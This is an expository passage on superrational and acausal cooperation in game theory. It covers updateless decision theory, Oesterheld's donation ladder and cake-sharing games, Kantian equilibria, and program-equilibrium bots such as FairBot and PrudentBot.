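Two of the mappings win. Both copies break the tie in the same way, for example by taking the winning mapping that comes first alphabetically, in which No. 1 chooses A and No. 2 chooses B. Each copy looks up the choice for her own number only after selecting the mapping.

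McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised procedure formally. The agent calculates the expected utility of every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability she assigns to history E if she adopts f, and U(E) is its utility. She picks the mapping f* with the highest expected utility. When she receives an input X, she responds with f*(X). Since she chooses f* without using X, copies who receive different inputs still choose the same mapping.

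An agent who chooses single actions could also win if she happened to believe from the start that No. 1 would choose A and No. 2 would choose B. But then her belief would already contain the solution, and the theory would not explain how she found it.

The revised procedure also depends on the copies putting the labels in the same order. If Omega had labeled the copies with a spade and a club, exact copies would still have agreed on which symbol came first. Two agents with different programs might not agree, even if both wanted to choose differently from each other.

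The symmetry argument applies again when players choose a whole mapping from situations to actions. Emmons and colleagues show this with taxis that differ in type and start from different places. If each taxi is equally likely to end up with any type and starting place, choosing a plan for every case is a symmetric game, even though driving the taxis afterwards is not. They call this the "veil of ignorance," after John Rawls's device of choosing principles of justice without knowing one's own place in society. Behind the veil, the players can look for the plan that is best if all adopt it. This plan tells each player how to respond to what she learns about her own situation, and is not a conditional policy of the kind that acausal traders use.

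### The donation ladder

In Wei Dai's case, knowing their numbers helps the copies. In other games, knowledge of one's position destroys cooperation. Oesterheld's donation ladder has a long list of players with similar decision procedures. A player who cooperates gives $5 to the next player on the list, and a player who defects gets $2 herself. The first player has nobody before her to give her anything, and the last has nobody to give to. Since no player can ever repay the one before her, a selfish player would have no causal reason to cooperate even if they played repeatedly. (In Oesterheld's donation circle, by contrast, every player has a predecessor.)

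If the players don't know their positions, each can take her own cooperation as evidence that the player before her cooperates too. On a list of 100, she has a 99% chance of having a predecessor. If she is sure they all choose alike, she expects $4.95 from cooperating and $2 from defecting. With less similar players, cooperating is still better if the dependence c exceeds about 0.4.

The players then learn their positions:

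1. No. 1 has no predecessor. She gets nothing if she cooperates and $2 if she defects, so she defects.
2. No. 2 can receive money only from No. 1. She can work out that No. 1 will defect, so her own choice is no longer evidence about No. 1's. She also gets nothing if she cooperates and $2 if she defects, so she defects.
3. No. 3 can work out that No. 2 will reason in this way, so she expects nothing from No. 2 and defects.
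4. Every later player can take the same step. No. 42 defects only because of what she infers about the 41 players before her.

Everyone ends up with $2, although 99 of the 100 players would have received $5 if all had cooperated. The players all reason in the same way, and No. 42's situation hardly differs from No. 41's. The usual argument for defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds is similar. It starts from the last round and works backwards.

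Oesterheld suggests that players far down the list might do better not to follow the chain of reasoning. No. 42 could observe that No. 41 is in almost the same situation and will probably make the same choice. But someone who has already understood the chain can hardly ignore it, and No. 1 will probably notice that nobody comes before her.

### The devious postal worker

No. 42 has to deduce what the others will do, whereas the postal worker in Oesterheld's variation of the donation game tells the players. If he tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect, she can expect $2 if she cooperates and $7 if she defects. If he predicts that all nineteen will cooperate, she can expect $38 if she cooperates and $43 if she defects.

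Oesterheld sums up the result as "lack of knowledge is evidential power." If only one player heard the forecast, that player would gain from it, but when all of them hear one, each gets far less than the $38 they could have had.

### The updateless reply and its cost

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before she learned her position, and keeps to it afterwards. She still responds to what she learns. If she bites into an apple and it tastes foul, she throws it away, because she would have planned to do that with a foul apple. In most situations, she makes the same choices as an agent who acts on the latest information.

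Oesterheld uses "counterfactual mugging" to show where they differ. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $10,000 only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses her $100, but an updateless agent still pays.

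In the donation game, updateless players cooperate whatever the postal worker says, and each gets $38. Cooperating only after a favourable forecast would be less safe, because if everyone followed that policy, a forecast that everyone will defect would also come true.

For the donation ladder, a short calculation compares four policies on a list of 100 players who all follow the same one:

| Policy | No. 1 | No. 2 | Nos. 3 to 99 | No. 100 | Average |
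|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defect | $2 | $2 | $2 each | $2 | $2.00 |
| All cooperate | $0 | $5 | $5 each | $5 | $4.95 |
| All except No. 1 cooperate | $2 | $0 | $5 each | $5 | $4.92 |
| All except No. 100 cooperate | $0 | $5 | $5 each | $7 | $4.97 |

Players who don't yet know their positions should prefer the policy in the last row, since No. 100 would give up $2 by cooperating without benefiting anyone. Her defection doesn't lead others to defect, because nobody depends on her. Exempting No. 1, however, costs the group $3, because she gains $2 and No. 2 loses $5. No. 2 would then have the same reason to ask for an exemption, and each further exemption would cost another $3.

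Under this policy, No. 1 gives up $2 and gets nothing back, and she knows this when she chooses. Before she knew her position, the policy raised her expected winnings from $2 to $4.97, but now that she knows she is No. 1, she can no longer expect that gain. Oesterheld concedes that No. 1 "wins" by defecting once she knows her position, unless she was already updateless or had committed herself beforehand.

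Oesterheld's main argument for updatelessness is that an agent who thinks ahead would commit herself to it. This gives a player a reason to adopt the policy before she knows her position, but not if she first hears of decision theory after learning that she is No. 1. Oesterheld mentions other justifications that don't rely on commitment, but considers them less obvious and not well established.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection to functional decision theory, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see that the million is in the box. An agent who follows the theory still takes only that box, because if the theory recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the million out. Schwarz complains that the theory treats what the agent can see as irrelevant. No. 1 could likewise complain that she is giving up $2 for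 the sake of positions she knows she isn't in. A defender can reply that a way of deciding that lets No. 1 defect does worse over the whole list. But No. 1 cares only about her own money, so this will persuade her only if she already judges a way of deciding by its results in every position she might have occupied.

Oesterheld thinks that real agents may often be unsure of their position. He imagines a civilization whose advisers want to seize the resources of a much weaker one it has discovered. If the civilization doesn't know whether stronger ones exist, it is like a player on the ladder who doesn't know her number. By sparing the weaker civilization, it gains evidence that stronger ones would spare it. A civilization that knew it was the strongest would be in No. 1's position. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might have a reason to hide, since if they all advertised their power,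 the strongest would learn that it had nothing to fear.

The players on the ladder each want money for themselves and have the same two options, so before they learn their positions, they can compare the same policies and rank them in the same order. Agents with different values may rank policies differently even at that stage. Oesterheld extends updatelessness to one such case, in which two agents with different tastes agree how to share cake before they know which flavour a machine will make. Wei Dai considered his own solution straightforward only for agents with the same source code and preferences. Reasoning about similarity had not been enough even for two copies of one agent, so he doubted that it would always lead agents with different preferences to a fair outcome. He suggested that such agents might need an explicit rule for merging their preferences.

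## What counts as the same choice when the players' options differ

In a twin prisoner's dilemma, "she will do what I do" means that if one twin cooperates, so does the other. The phrase no longer has that clear meaning when the other player has different options or payoffs. In Finnveden's game, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send her any amount. If Bob reasons as Alice does, he might send $1 because she spent $1, $5 because he received $5, or something in between, and any of these could count as the same choice as hers.

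### Superrational cake cutting

Oesterheld presents the problem as a game about cake. Three players make decisions in strongly correlated ways. They know each other's tastes and what each owns, but they cannot communicate. Each player may send the others one box each, containing any amount of her cake, and she receives their boxes only after sending her own. A player's utility rises in proportion to the cake she eats.

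| | Owns | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Utility if nobody sends anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping all one's cake is the dominant choice, just as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma. Yet the players could redistribute the cakes so that all three gain. Oesterheld gives the first redistribution below and points out that there are infinitely many others. The other two come from simple arithmetic.

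| | Player 1 ends with | Player 2 ends with | Player 3 ends with | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla | 5, 4, 2 |
| Second | 2 vanilla | 2 strawberry | 2 vanilla | 4, 8, 2 |
| Third | 2 vanilla | 1 strawberry | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 4, 4, 3 |

Each player prefers a different one of the three redistributions. Player 2 can make the same gifts in all of them, sending one vanilla cake to player 1 and two to player 3. In return she gets a strawberry cake from player 3, or one from each of the others, or one from player 1. Even if she is certain that the others reason as she does, she can't tell from her own gifts how much she will get back or who will send it. In the first redistribution, player 1 doesn't have to send anything, so her part in the cooperation looks the same as acting selfishly.

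An evidential decision theorist needs to know the probability of every combination of gifts by the others, given each gift she might make. In a symmetric game, the players' similarity largely determines these probabilities. Oesterheld writes that in the cake game they are hard to assign even if the players' decision procedures are identical. It is also unclear how much each player deserves.

Oesterheld regards symmetry as a matter of degree. If one player in a donation game gains slightly more than the others from cooperation, it may still be obvious what everyone should do.

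### Which maxim?

Oesterheld's comparison with Kant's maxims fits the cake game well. Elizabeth Anscombe complained in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that Kant's rule is useless until someone stipulates which descriptions of an act are relevant. Player 2's gifts fit at least three maxims, which would lead the other players to act differently:

- **"Give away everything you own."** Player 1 gives up both her cakes, and player 3 gives up her strawberry cake.
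- **"Give away the flavour you like less."** Player 1 gives up her strawberry cake. Player 3 likes both flavours equally, so she keeps hers.
- **"Send each cake to someone with a stronger relative taste for that flavour."** Players 1 and 3 both give up their strawberry cakes, and player 1 keeps her vanilla.

Some maxims are easy to rule out, such as Dennis's policy of exempting himself by name. But a maxim that mentions tastes or holdings may be reasonable, because these, unlike names, determine the payoffs in the cake game.

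### Keeping to symmetric games

Tohmé and Viglizzo avoid the problem by restricting superrationality to symmetric games. They call a shared choice "superrationally justifiable" if it is the best shared choice for every player. Asymmetric games may have no such choice, even if all the players have the same actions.

One example is the battle of the sexes, a standard game in which two players each choose boxing or ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The first player would like both to choose boxing and the second would like both to choose ballet, so neither action is justifiable.

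Randomizing does not help. If both choose boxing with probability p, the first player expects 3p² − 2p + 1 and the second expects 3p² − 4p + 2. The first is highest at p = 1 and the second at p = 0. (Tohmé and Viglizzo give 1/3 and 2/3 as the best probabilities. These are actually the worst ones, but their conclusion that the players disagree is still correct.)

Whether the game is symmetric depends on how one describes the options, because the description defines what counts as "the same choice." Suppose the same players choose between "my favourite" and "the other's favourite" instead of between boxing and ballet. Both now have the same two options, and the payoffs stay the same when they swap places. If both choose their own favourite with probability p, each expects 3p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The symmetry argument now applies, but each player expects only 0.75, less than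 the 1 she would get if they always went to the other player's favourite.

An asymmetric game can also have a justifiable action that is a poor choice. In another of Tohmé and Viglizzo's examples, both players get 1 if both choose b, and nothing if both choose a. If the first chooses b and the second chooses a, both get 2. The best shared choice is b, but both would do better if the second chose a. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore limit the concept to games in which everyone is in the same position, so it gives no answer for the cake players or for the paperclip maker and the staple maker.

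### Perfect prediction

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) extends superrationality to asymmetric games by dropping the requirement that players choose alike. He assumes instead that every player is rational and foresees the outcome, and that both would still have been true if any player had chosen differently. A player who considers another option must then suppose that the others would have foreseen it and responded rationally.

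Fourny considers games with a finite number of options, no randomizing and no ties, so that each player strictly prefers one of any two outcomes. His procedure eliminates outcomes in rounds:

1. For each of a player's options, find the worst payoff it could give her. The highest of these worst payoffs is her guarantee.
2. Eliminate every outcome that gives any player less than her guarantee.
3. Recalculate the guarantees from the remaining outcomes, ignoring any option that has none left.
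4. Repeat until there is one outcome left, or none.

In symbols, if S is the set of remaining outcomes, an outcome o survives the next round only if every player i satisfies

uᵢ(o) ≥ maxₐ min_b uᵢ(a, b),

where a is an option for player i, b is a combination of the others' options, and the pair (a, b) must still be in S.

One of Fourny's examples has the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

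| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing Right. Only Top-Left, Bottom-Centre and Bottom-Right give both players at least these amounts. If the players consider only these three outcomes, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8. Only Top-Left meets both new guarantees, so the players get 6 and 8. In the Nash equilibrium, Bottom-Right, they would get 5 and 6.

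The row player could get 7 instead of 6 by switching to Bottom if the column player stayed with Left. But on Fourny's assumptions, the column player would have foreseen her choice and avoided Left, which would have given him 0.

The same procedure leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without using the game's symmetry. The first round eliminates the outcomes in which only one player defects, and the second eliminates mutual defection. Fourny proves that at most one outcome survives in any game, and that no other outcome is better than the survivor for everyone. The surviving outcome may still be worse for one player than a Nash equilibrium.

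Sometimes nothing survives, because no remaining outcome gives all the players their guarantees at once. This happens in a version of the battle of the sexes without ties:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the first round, each player is guaranteed 1, which eliminates Bottom-Left. In the second, each is guaranteed 2, which eliminates Top-Right. The row player is now guaranteed 3 from Top, and the column player is guaranteed 3 from Right. No outcome gives them both 3, so the third round eliminates all the remaining outcomes. Fourny tried 12 million games with three options for each player and found an equilibrium in 9 million of them.

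The procedure is therefore of little use when both players want to cooperate but disagree about the terms. It doesn't apply directly to the cake game either, because that game has infinitely many possible gifts and many ties. Fourny suggests breaking ties by adding a little noise to the payoffs, but then the noise may determine which outcome survives. His assumptions are also much stronger than similarity. Two near-copies may have good reason to expect each other to make the same choice in the same situation, but that doesn't mean each would correctly foresee every choice the other might have made in a different one.

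### Scaling and adding contributions

Players with different payoffs may still contribute something measurable, such as hours of work. The economist John Roemer proposes a test for such cases in *How We Cooperate* (2019). Contributions form what he calls a Kantian equilibrium if no player would want everyone's contribution to be multiplied by the same factor. In another version of the test, no player would want the same amount to be added to everyone's contribution.

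Let xᵢ be player i's contribution and Vᵢ her payoff. The contributions form a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if every player's payoff Vᵢ(rx₁, …, rxₙ) is highest at r = 1. They form an additive Kantian equilibrium if every player's payoff Vᵢ(x₁ + t, …, xₙ + t) is highest at t = 0.

Suppose two farmers, Ann and Ben, maintain a shared irrigation channel. Every hour of work by either of them is worth $9 to Ann and $4 to Ben. Working x hours costs a farmer the equivalent of x²/2 dollars in effort. A short calculation gives the following results:

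| | Ann's hours | Ben's hours | Ann's net gain | Ben's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each considers only her or his own hours | 9 | 4 | $76.50 | $44 |
| Multiplicative equilibrium | 15 | 10 | $112.50 | $50 |
| Additive equilibrium | 18 | 8 | $72 | $72 |

In the multiplicative case, scaling both farmers' hours by r gives Ann 225r − 112.5r² dollars and Ben 100r − 50r² dollars. Both are highest at r = 1. In the additive case, one more hour from each farmer would bring Ann $18 and Ben $8, which is what that hour would cost each of them.

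Both Kantian equilibria are efficient, meaning no other choice of hours would make one farmer better off without making the other worse off. But they divide the gains very differently. Ann does better than in the selfish outcome if "the same" means the same factor, and worse if it means the same amount. Even if Ann and Ben are near-copies, they can't work out which definition to use from that alone.

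The additive rule also depends on the units. If Ben contributed money instead of hours, the farmers would have to decide how many dollars count as one hour. The multiplicative rule avoids this problem but doesn't work well when a contribution is zero. If neither farmer works, multiplying their hours by any factor makes no difference, so doing nothing passes the test. In Oesterheld's redistribution of the cakes, player 1 sends nothing, so scaling up her gift wouldn't change it.

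Roemer's test also doesn't establish that one player's contribution is evidence about another's. Ann can use it to identify which changes to compare, but she needs some other reason to believe that Ben's hours would change along with hers.

### Choosing the same procedure

Alice may not know which transfer from Bob corresponds to her $1, but it is clearer what it would mean for Bob to decide by the same procedure. Oesterheld and Finnveden both look for similarity in how the players decide. The players choose the same decision procedure, which then leads them to different acts.

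In Oesterheld's version, the players choose a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of all their utility functions. If each player's choice of a function means that the others choose it too, each should work out the joint plan that maximizes the sum and carry out her own part. Setting the weights is a problem of dividing the gains fairly.

Suppose Alice wants paperclips and Bob wants staples. Alice has $6 and can make paperclips for $6 each or staples for $1 each. Bob has $12, and either product costs him $6. On their own, Alice makes one paperclip and Bob makes two staples. Now suppose both count a paperclip as worth two staples. Alice can make one paperclip, worth 2, or six staples, worth 6, so she makes staples. Bob can make two staples, worth 2, or two paperclips, worth 4, so he makes paperclips. Together they make two paperclips and six staples, which is better by both agents'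 own values.

Alice and Bob can each work out their part without knowing what the other is making. This is possible because each agent's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action:

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ,₁(a₁) + … + uᵢ,ₙ(aₙ).

Oesterheld proves that if every player's utility has this form, so does the compromise. He thinks the assumption is natural for agents in distant parts of the universe, who cannot interfere with each other's work. One exception is an agent who wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere and doesn't care about further ones. Whether another civilization should work on a proof for this agent's sake depends on what everyone else is doing.

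The method does not solve the cake game. With the values in the first table and equal weights, the sum is largest when player 1 gets all the vanilla cake and player 2 gets all the strawberry. Player 3 then gets nothing, although she could have kept a cake of her own. If her weight is doubled, vanilla cake adds as much to the sum when she eats it as when player 1 does, so the players still don't know how to divide it. Oesterheld concludes that once the players know who owns what, no set of weights reliably makes all three better off.

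### Finnveden's joint policy

Finnveden defines an "action" broadly enough to include thinking a certain thought or deciding by a certain algorithm. If Alice resolves to be more willing to help other value systems, for example, it is fairly clear what the corresponding resolution would be for Bob. Finnveden then proposes a more exact procedure. An agent considers everyone else who is trying to decide what to do, and looks for a joint policy that assigns an action to each of them and meets three conditions:

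1. She expects her own values to do better if she follows the policy than if she simply pursues them. To judge this, she estimates how much more likely the others are to follow such a procedure if she does.
2. Every other agent expects the same for his or her own values, given his or her own estimates.
3. The policy is easy to agree on. It divides the gains fairly, leaves no improvement that everyone would welcome, and either stands out as a natural choice or still works if other agents arrive at a slightly different policy.

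In the game with the $1 payment, suppose each player thinks following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the policy has Bob send t dollars, Alice expects to gain 0.5t − 1 and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − t. Both gains are positive if t is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about $0.17. The policy, rather than any resemblance between the two acts, therefore determines which payment by Bob is equivalent to Alice's $1 payment.

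Finnveden expects others to follow the procedure because the argument for it is very general. Alice follows it because it requires her to give something up only when she can expect to gain overall. This reason doesn't depend on paperclips or her particular options, so it applies equally to Bob.

Wei Dai's labelled copies also chose a whole plan before looking up their own parts, but unlike Alice and Bob, they had the advantage of ranking the plans identically.

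### Similar agents with different procedures

Two agents may both follow a rule that gives weight to the other's values and still choose different compromises. Suppose Alice counts a paperclip as worth two staples, as before, but Bob counts the two as equal. Alice switches to staples. Bob therefore has no reason to switch to paperclips, and he keeps making staples. There are now eight staples and no paperclips, and Alice would have done better by ignoring Bob.

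Choosing a procedure may itself be an asymmetric game. Suppose one procedure would give Alice 3 and Bob 2, another would give Alice 2 and Bob 3, and both get nothing if they choose differently. This is another battle of the sexes, with procedures in place of boxing and ballet. The players have the same options, but they disagree about which shared choice is best. Choosing between procedures instead of actions helps only if the players' reasons for choosing a procedure don't depend on who benefits.

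Oesterheld identifies a related danger in choosing weights. If an agent accepts a way of setting them because she already knows it favours her, her acceptance is weak evidence of what the agents it harms will do. Those agents are more likely to reason as she did and choose a method that favours them.

Agents could avoid this bias by choosing a procedure before they learn their positions, as updateless agents do. But Alice already knows that she wants paperclips, and she may see no reason to judge procedures as if she did not yet know whether she would want paperclips or staples.

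An agent can also choose a vaguer procedure, which others are more likely to share. For example, many kinds of agents could resolve to help other value systems when they would give up little by doing so. That resolution would probably lead player 2 to give away some vanilla cake, but she couldn't infer from it whether to expect one strawberry cake or two. A procedure exact enough to determine that includes many details on which similar agents might differ.

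Finnveden raises the same concern about his own proposal. Real agents would have to guess at one another's beliefs and one another's beliefs about those beliefs. He also asks whether a person's rough attempt at the procedure is evidence that more sophisticated agents will carry out an advanced version of it, since they might change it considerably on reflection.

Small differences between the players' procedures may not matter much. If Bob's version leads him to send $2.25 instead of $2.33, Alice's expected gain falls from about $0.17 to about $0.13, but she still has a reason to pay. Oesterheld thinks that ordinary intuitions about fairness, which are enough for most negotiations, may also secure many of the benefits of superrational cooperation. This is more plausible when a wide range of policies would benefit everyone than when a slightly different choice leaves someone with nothing.

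### Alternatives to the procedure

Even if similar agents all think of the same procedure, they might not follow it. In his first two conditions, Finnveden compares following the procedure with just pursuing one's own values. He acknowledges that agents have other options, including procedures for cooperating with only some of the others.

He illustrates this with a game for three players, here called Ida, Jon and Kay. Each has a button:

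- Ida's takes $1 each from her and Kay and gives Jon $3.
- Jon's takes $1 each from him and Kay and gives Ida $3.
- Kay's takes $1 from her and gives Ida and Jon $1 each.

The players can also transfer money to one another.

| | Ida | Jon | Kay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ida and Jon press | $2 | $2 | −$2 |
| All press | $3 | $3 | −$3 |
| All press, and Ida and Jon each send Kay $2 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
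| All press, and Ida and Jon each send Kay $0.75 | $2.25 | $2.25 | −$1.50 |

If the alternative is that nobody cooperates, giving everyone $1 looks like a fair joint policy. But Ida can reason that if she cooperates with Jon and leaves Kay out, Jon will probably do the same, and they will each get $2. No transfer can make all three content, because Ida and Jon would need at least $2 each and Kay at least $0, a total of $4, and the players have only $3 between them when everyone presses.

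The symmetry between Ida and Jon gives them a reason to exclude Kay. Oesterheld argues more generally that an agent who looks for ways to exclude others has reason to fear that others will exclude her. Ida has little to fear within this game, because she has already secured Jon's cooperation and Kay's button is worth only $1 to her. She would have more to fear if she expected to play many such games and might be in Kay's position in some of them. Finnveden makes a similar exception for a wider setting in which treating people fairly is important.

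Kay would prefer that nobody cooperated. But if she accepts that Ida and Jon will press their buttons whatever she does, her best hope is that helping them is evidence that they will compensate her. In the last row of the table, she loses $1.50 instead of $2, and the other two also do better than they would without her. Kay would reach this result only if her procedure compared helping with Ida and Jon cooperating without her, rather than with everyone being selfish. Finnveden doesn't know how to build this comparison into a general procedure, or whether it would be reasonable for Kay to believe that her help makes compensation more likely.

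## Acting on a prediction of the other party's policy

In the symmetry argument, an agent helps because her choice is evidence that a similar agent will choose the same way. She can also have a reason to help someone unlike her, if his policy is to help only those who help him. For example, a customer pays a vending machine, which is nothing like her, because it releases a drink only after it receives a coin. Acausal traders can't wait to see whether the other has helped. Each has to act on a prediction of the other's policy, which also depends on a prediction.

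Game theorists model such policies exactly with the program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. The players may differ in any way, since only the programs determine the actions.

### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes the program-game version of the prisoner's dilemma. If the players submit programs p and q, player i receives uᵢ(p(q), q(p)), where p(q) is what p does after reading q. A program that never finishes can count as defecting. Programs may refer to their own text. If the rules don't supply that text, a player can write a quine, which is a program that reproduces its own text.

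Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, observes that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that can be compared with other files. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee described it in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. With Hofstadter's payoffs, two players who both submit CliqueBot get $3 each. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's CliqueBot defects and the first player gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch.

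CliqueBot cooperates with its copy, as a superrational player does, but for a different reason. A player who considers submitting another program can hold her opponent's program fixed, as Binmore insists she should, but the opponent's program would read a different file and so behave differently. Cooperation is therefore a best reply in the ordinary sense, and a causal decision theorist can accept it. Binmore suggested in the 1980s that game theorists could model players as machines that exchange their code before a game, though he still considered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational.

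Fourny contrasts program equilibrium with his own theory of perfect prediction. Programs can punish a player who departs from the agreed text, but a program game doesn't imply that the two texts would still have matched if one player had chosen differently. Program equilibrium doesn't need such a claim, although the symmetry argument does.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it responds to wording instead of behaviour, so an extra space in its opponent's text makes it defect. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

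### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Peano Arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and it can also express facts about programs whose text has been coded as numbers. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so Barasz and colleagues call FairBot "unexploitable."

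It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Let □A mean that A has a proof in Peano Arithmetic. The argument then runs as follows:

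1. If B has a proof, the first FairBot finds it and cooperates, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B. Both facts follow from the programs' text, so Peano Arithmetic can prove them.
2. If A and B both have proofs, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B). In words, if "A and B" has a proof, it is true.
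5. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, applies to Peano Arithmetic and stronger systems. If such a system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true," it can also prove X itself. Taking "A and B" as X, Peano Arithmetic proves that both FairBots cooperate.
6. Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and each cooperates.

The argument does not assume that the two programs do the same thing. Barasz and colleagues offer a shorter proof that relies on the programs being identical, but they call the identity accidental and give the longer proof to show what produces the cooperation. FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. So do FairBots that search for proofs in different proof systems, if both systems can prove everything that a suitable common system can.

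FairBot, as defined, has no limit on how long it searches. A practical version would check only proofs up to a certain length, and the result still holds if the limit is high enough.

The result also depends on which action requires a proof. Consider a program that defects if it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. Its definition is FairBot's with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, so the same argument leads two copies of it to defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use this exchange to determine how the program fares against a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. In their proof system, exchanging the two words turns any proof into another of equal length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.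 The more trusting program cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. With Hofstadter's payoffs, FairBot then receives $3, when it could have received $5 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this loss by cooperating only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and a second proof that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

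The second proof uses Peano Arithmetic with an added axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove, for example, that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out that such a proof exists. If it were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates.

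The table gives the action that the program in each row takes against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **DefectBot** | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **CliqueBot** | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
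| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **PrudentBot** | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other although they are different programs and treat CooperateBot differently. To tell FairBot from CooperateBot, PrudentBot must check how each treats a third party, because both provably cooperate with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot.

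Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against a program that always cooperates, which some readers may think unfair. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so she is formally in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that cooperates. Yet nobody thinks she should spread the virus in return, since it would have behaved the same way whatever she did.

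No program is best against every opponent, because for any program there could be an opponent that cooperates with everything except that program. A conditional policy can reward or punish any feature of a program, including features unrelated to helping. Barasz and colleagues think such arbitrary opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory way to define an optimal program that leaves those opponents out of account.

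### Running the other program

Proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice. A program could instead run its opponent and see what the opponent does. But if each program begins by running the other, neither finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, prevents endless mutual simulation by using a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every level has a chance ε of stopping the chain. If ε is 5%, the chain has 20 levels on average. The last level always cooperates and every level above copies it, so the two programs always cooperate.

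With Hofstadter's payoffs and the same ε, DefectBot would average 0.05 × $5 + 0.95 × $1 = $1.20 against Oesterheld's program, compared with the $3 a cooperator gets. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His program only simulates the earlier rounds.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain why the method breaks down with more than two players. In a three-player game, each program has to run two others, each of which runs two more, and the simulations multiply faster than the random element ends them. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation remain. Each program passes a later part of the sequence to the programs it runs, so that they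 stop sooner. They also prove that, without a shared sequence, programs that simulate each other cannot reach every outcome that programs comparing texts can.

### The folk theorem and its cost

Tennenholtz also worked out which outcomes program equilibria can produce. His result is a folk theorem, a name game theorists use for results of this kind about repeated games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

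- The players can produce the payoffs by some choice of actions, with each player randomizing independently if necessary.
- Every player gets at least her minimax payoff, the lowest amount to which the others can hold her when she responds as well as she can.

The programs that achieve these payoffs resemble CliqueBot. Each plays its part in the agreed outcome if the other program has the expected text, and otherwise holds the other player to her minimax payoff. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* extends the result to programs in general by reducing a player's payoff according to the computing time used.

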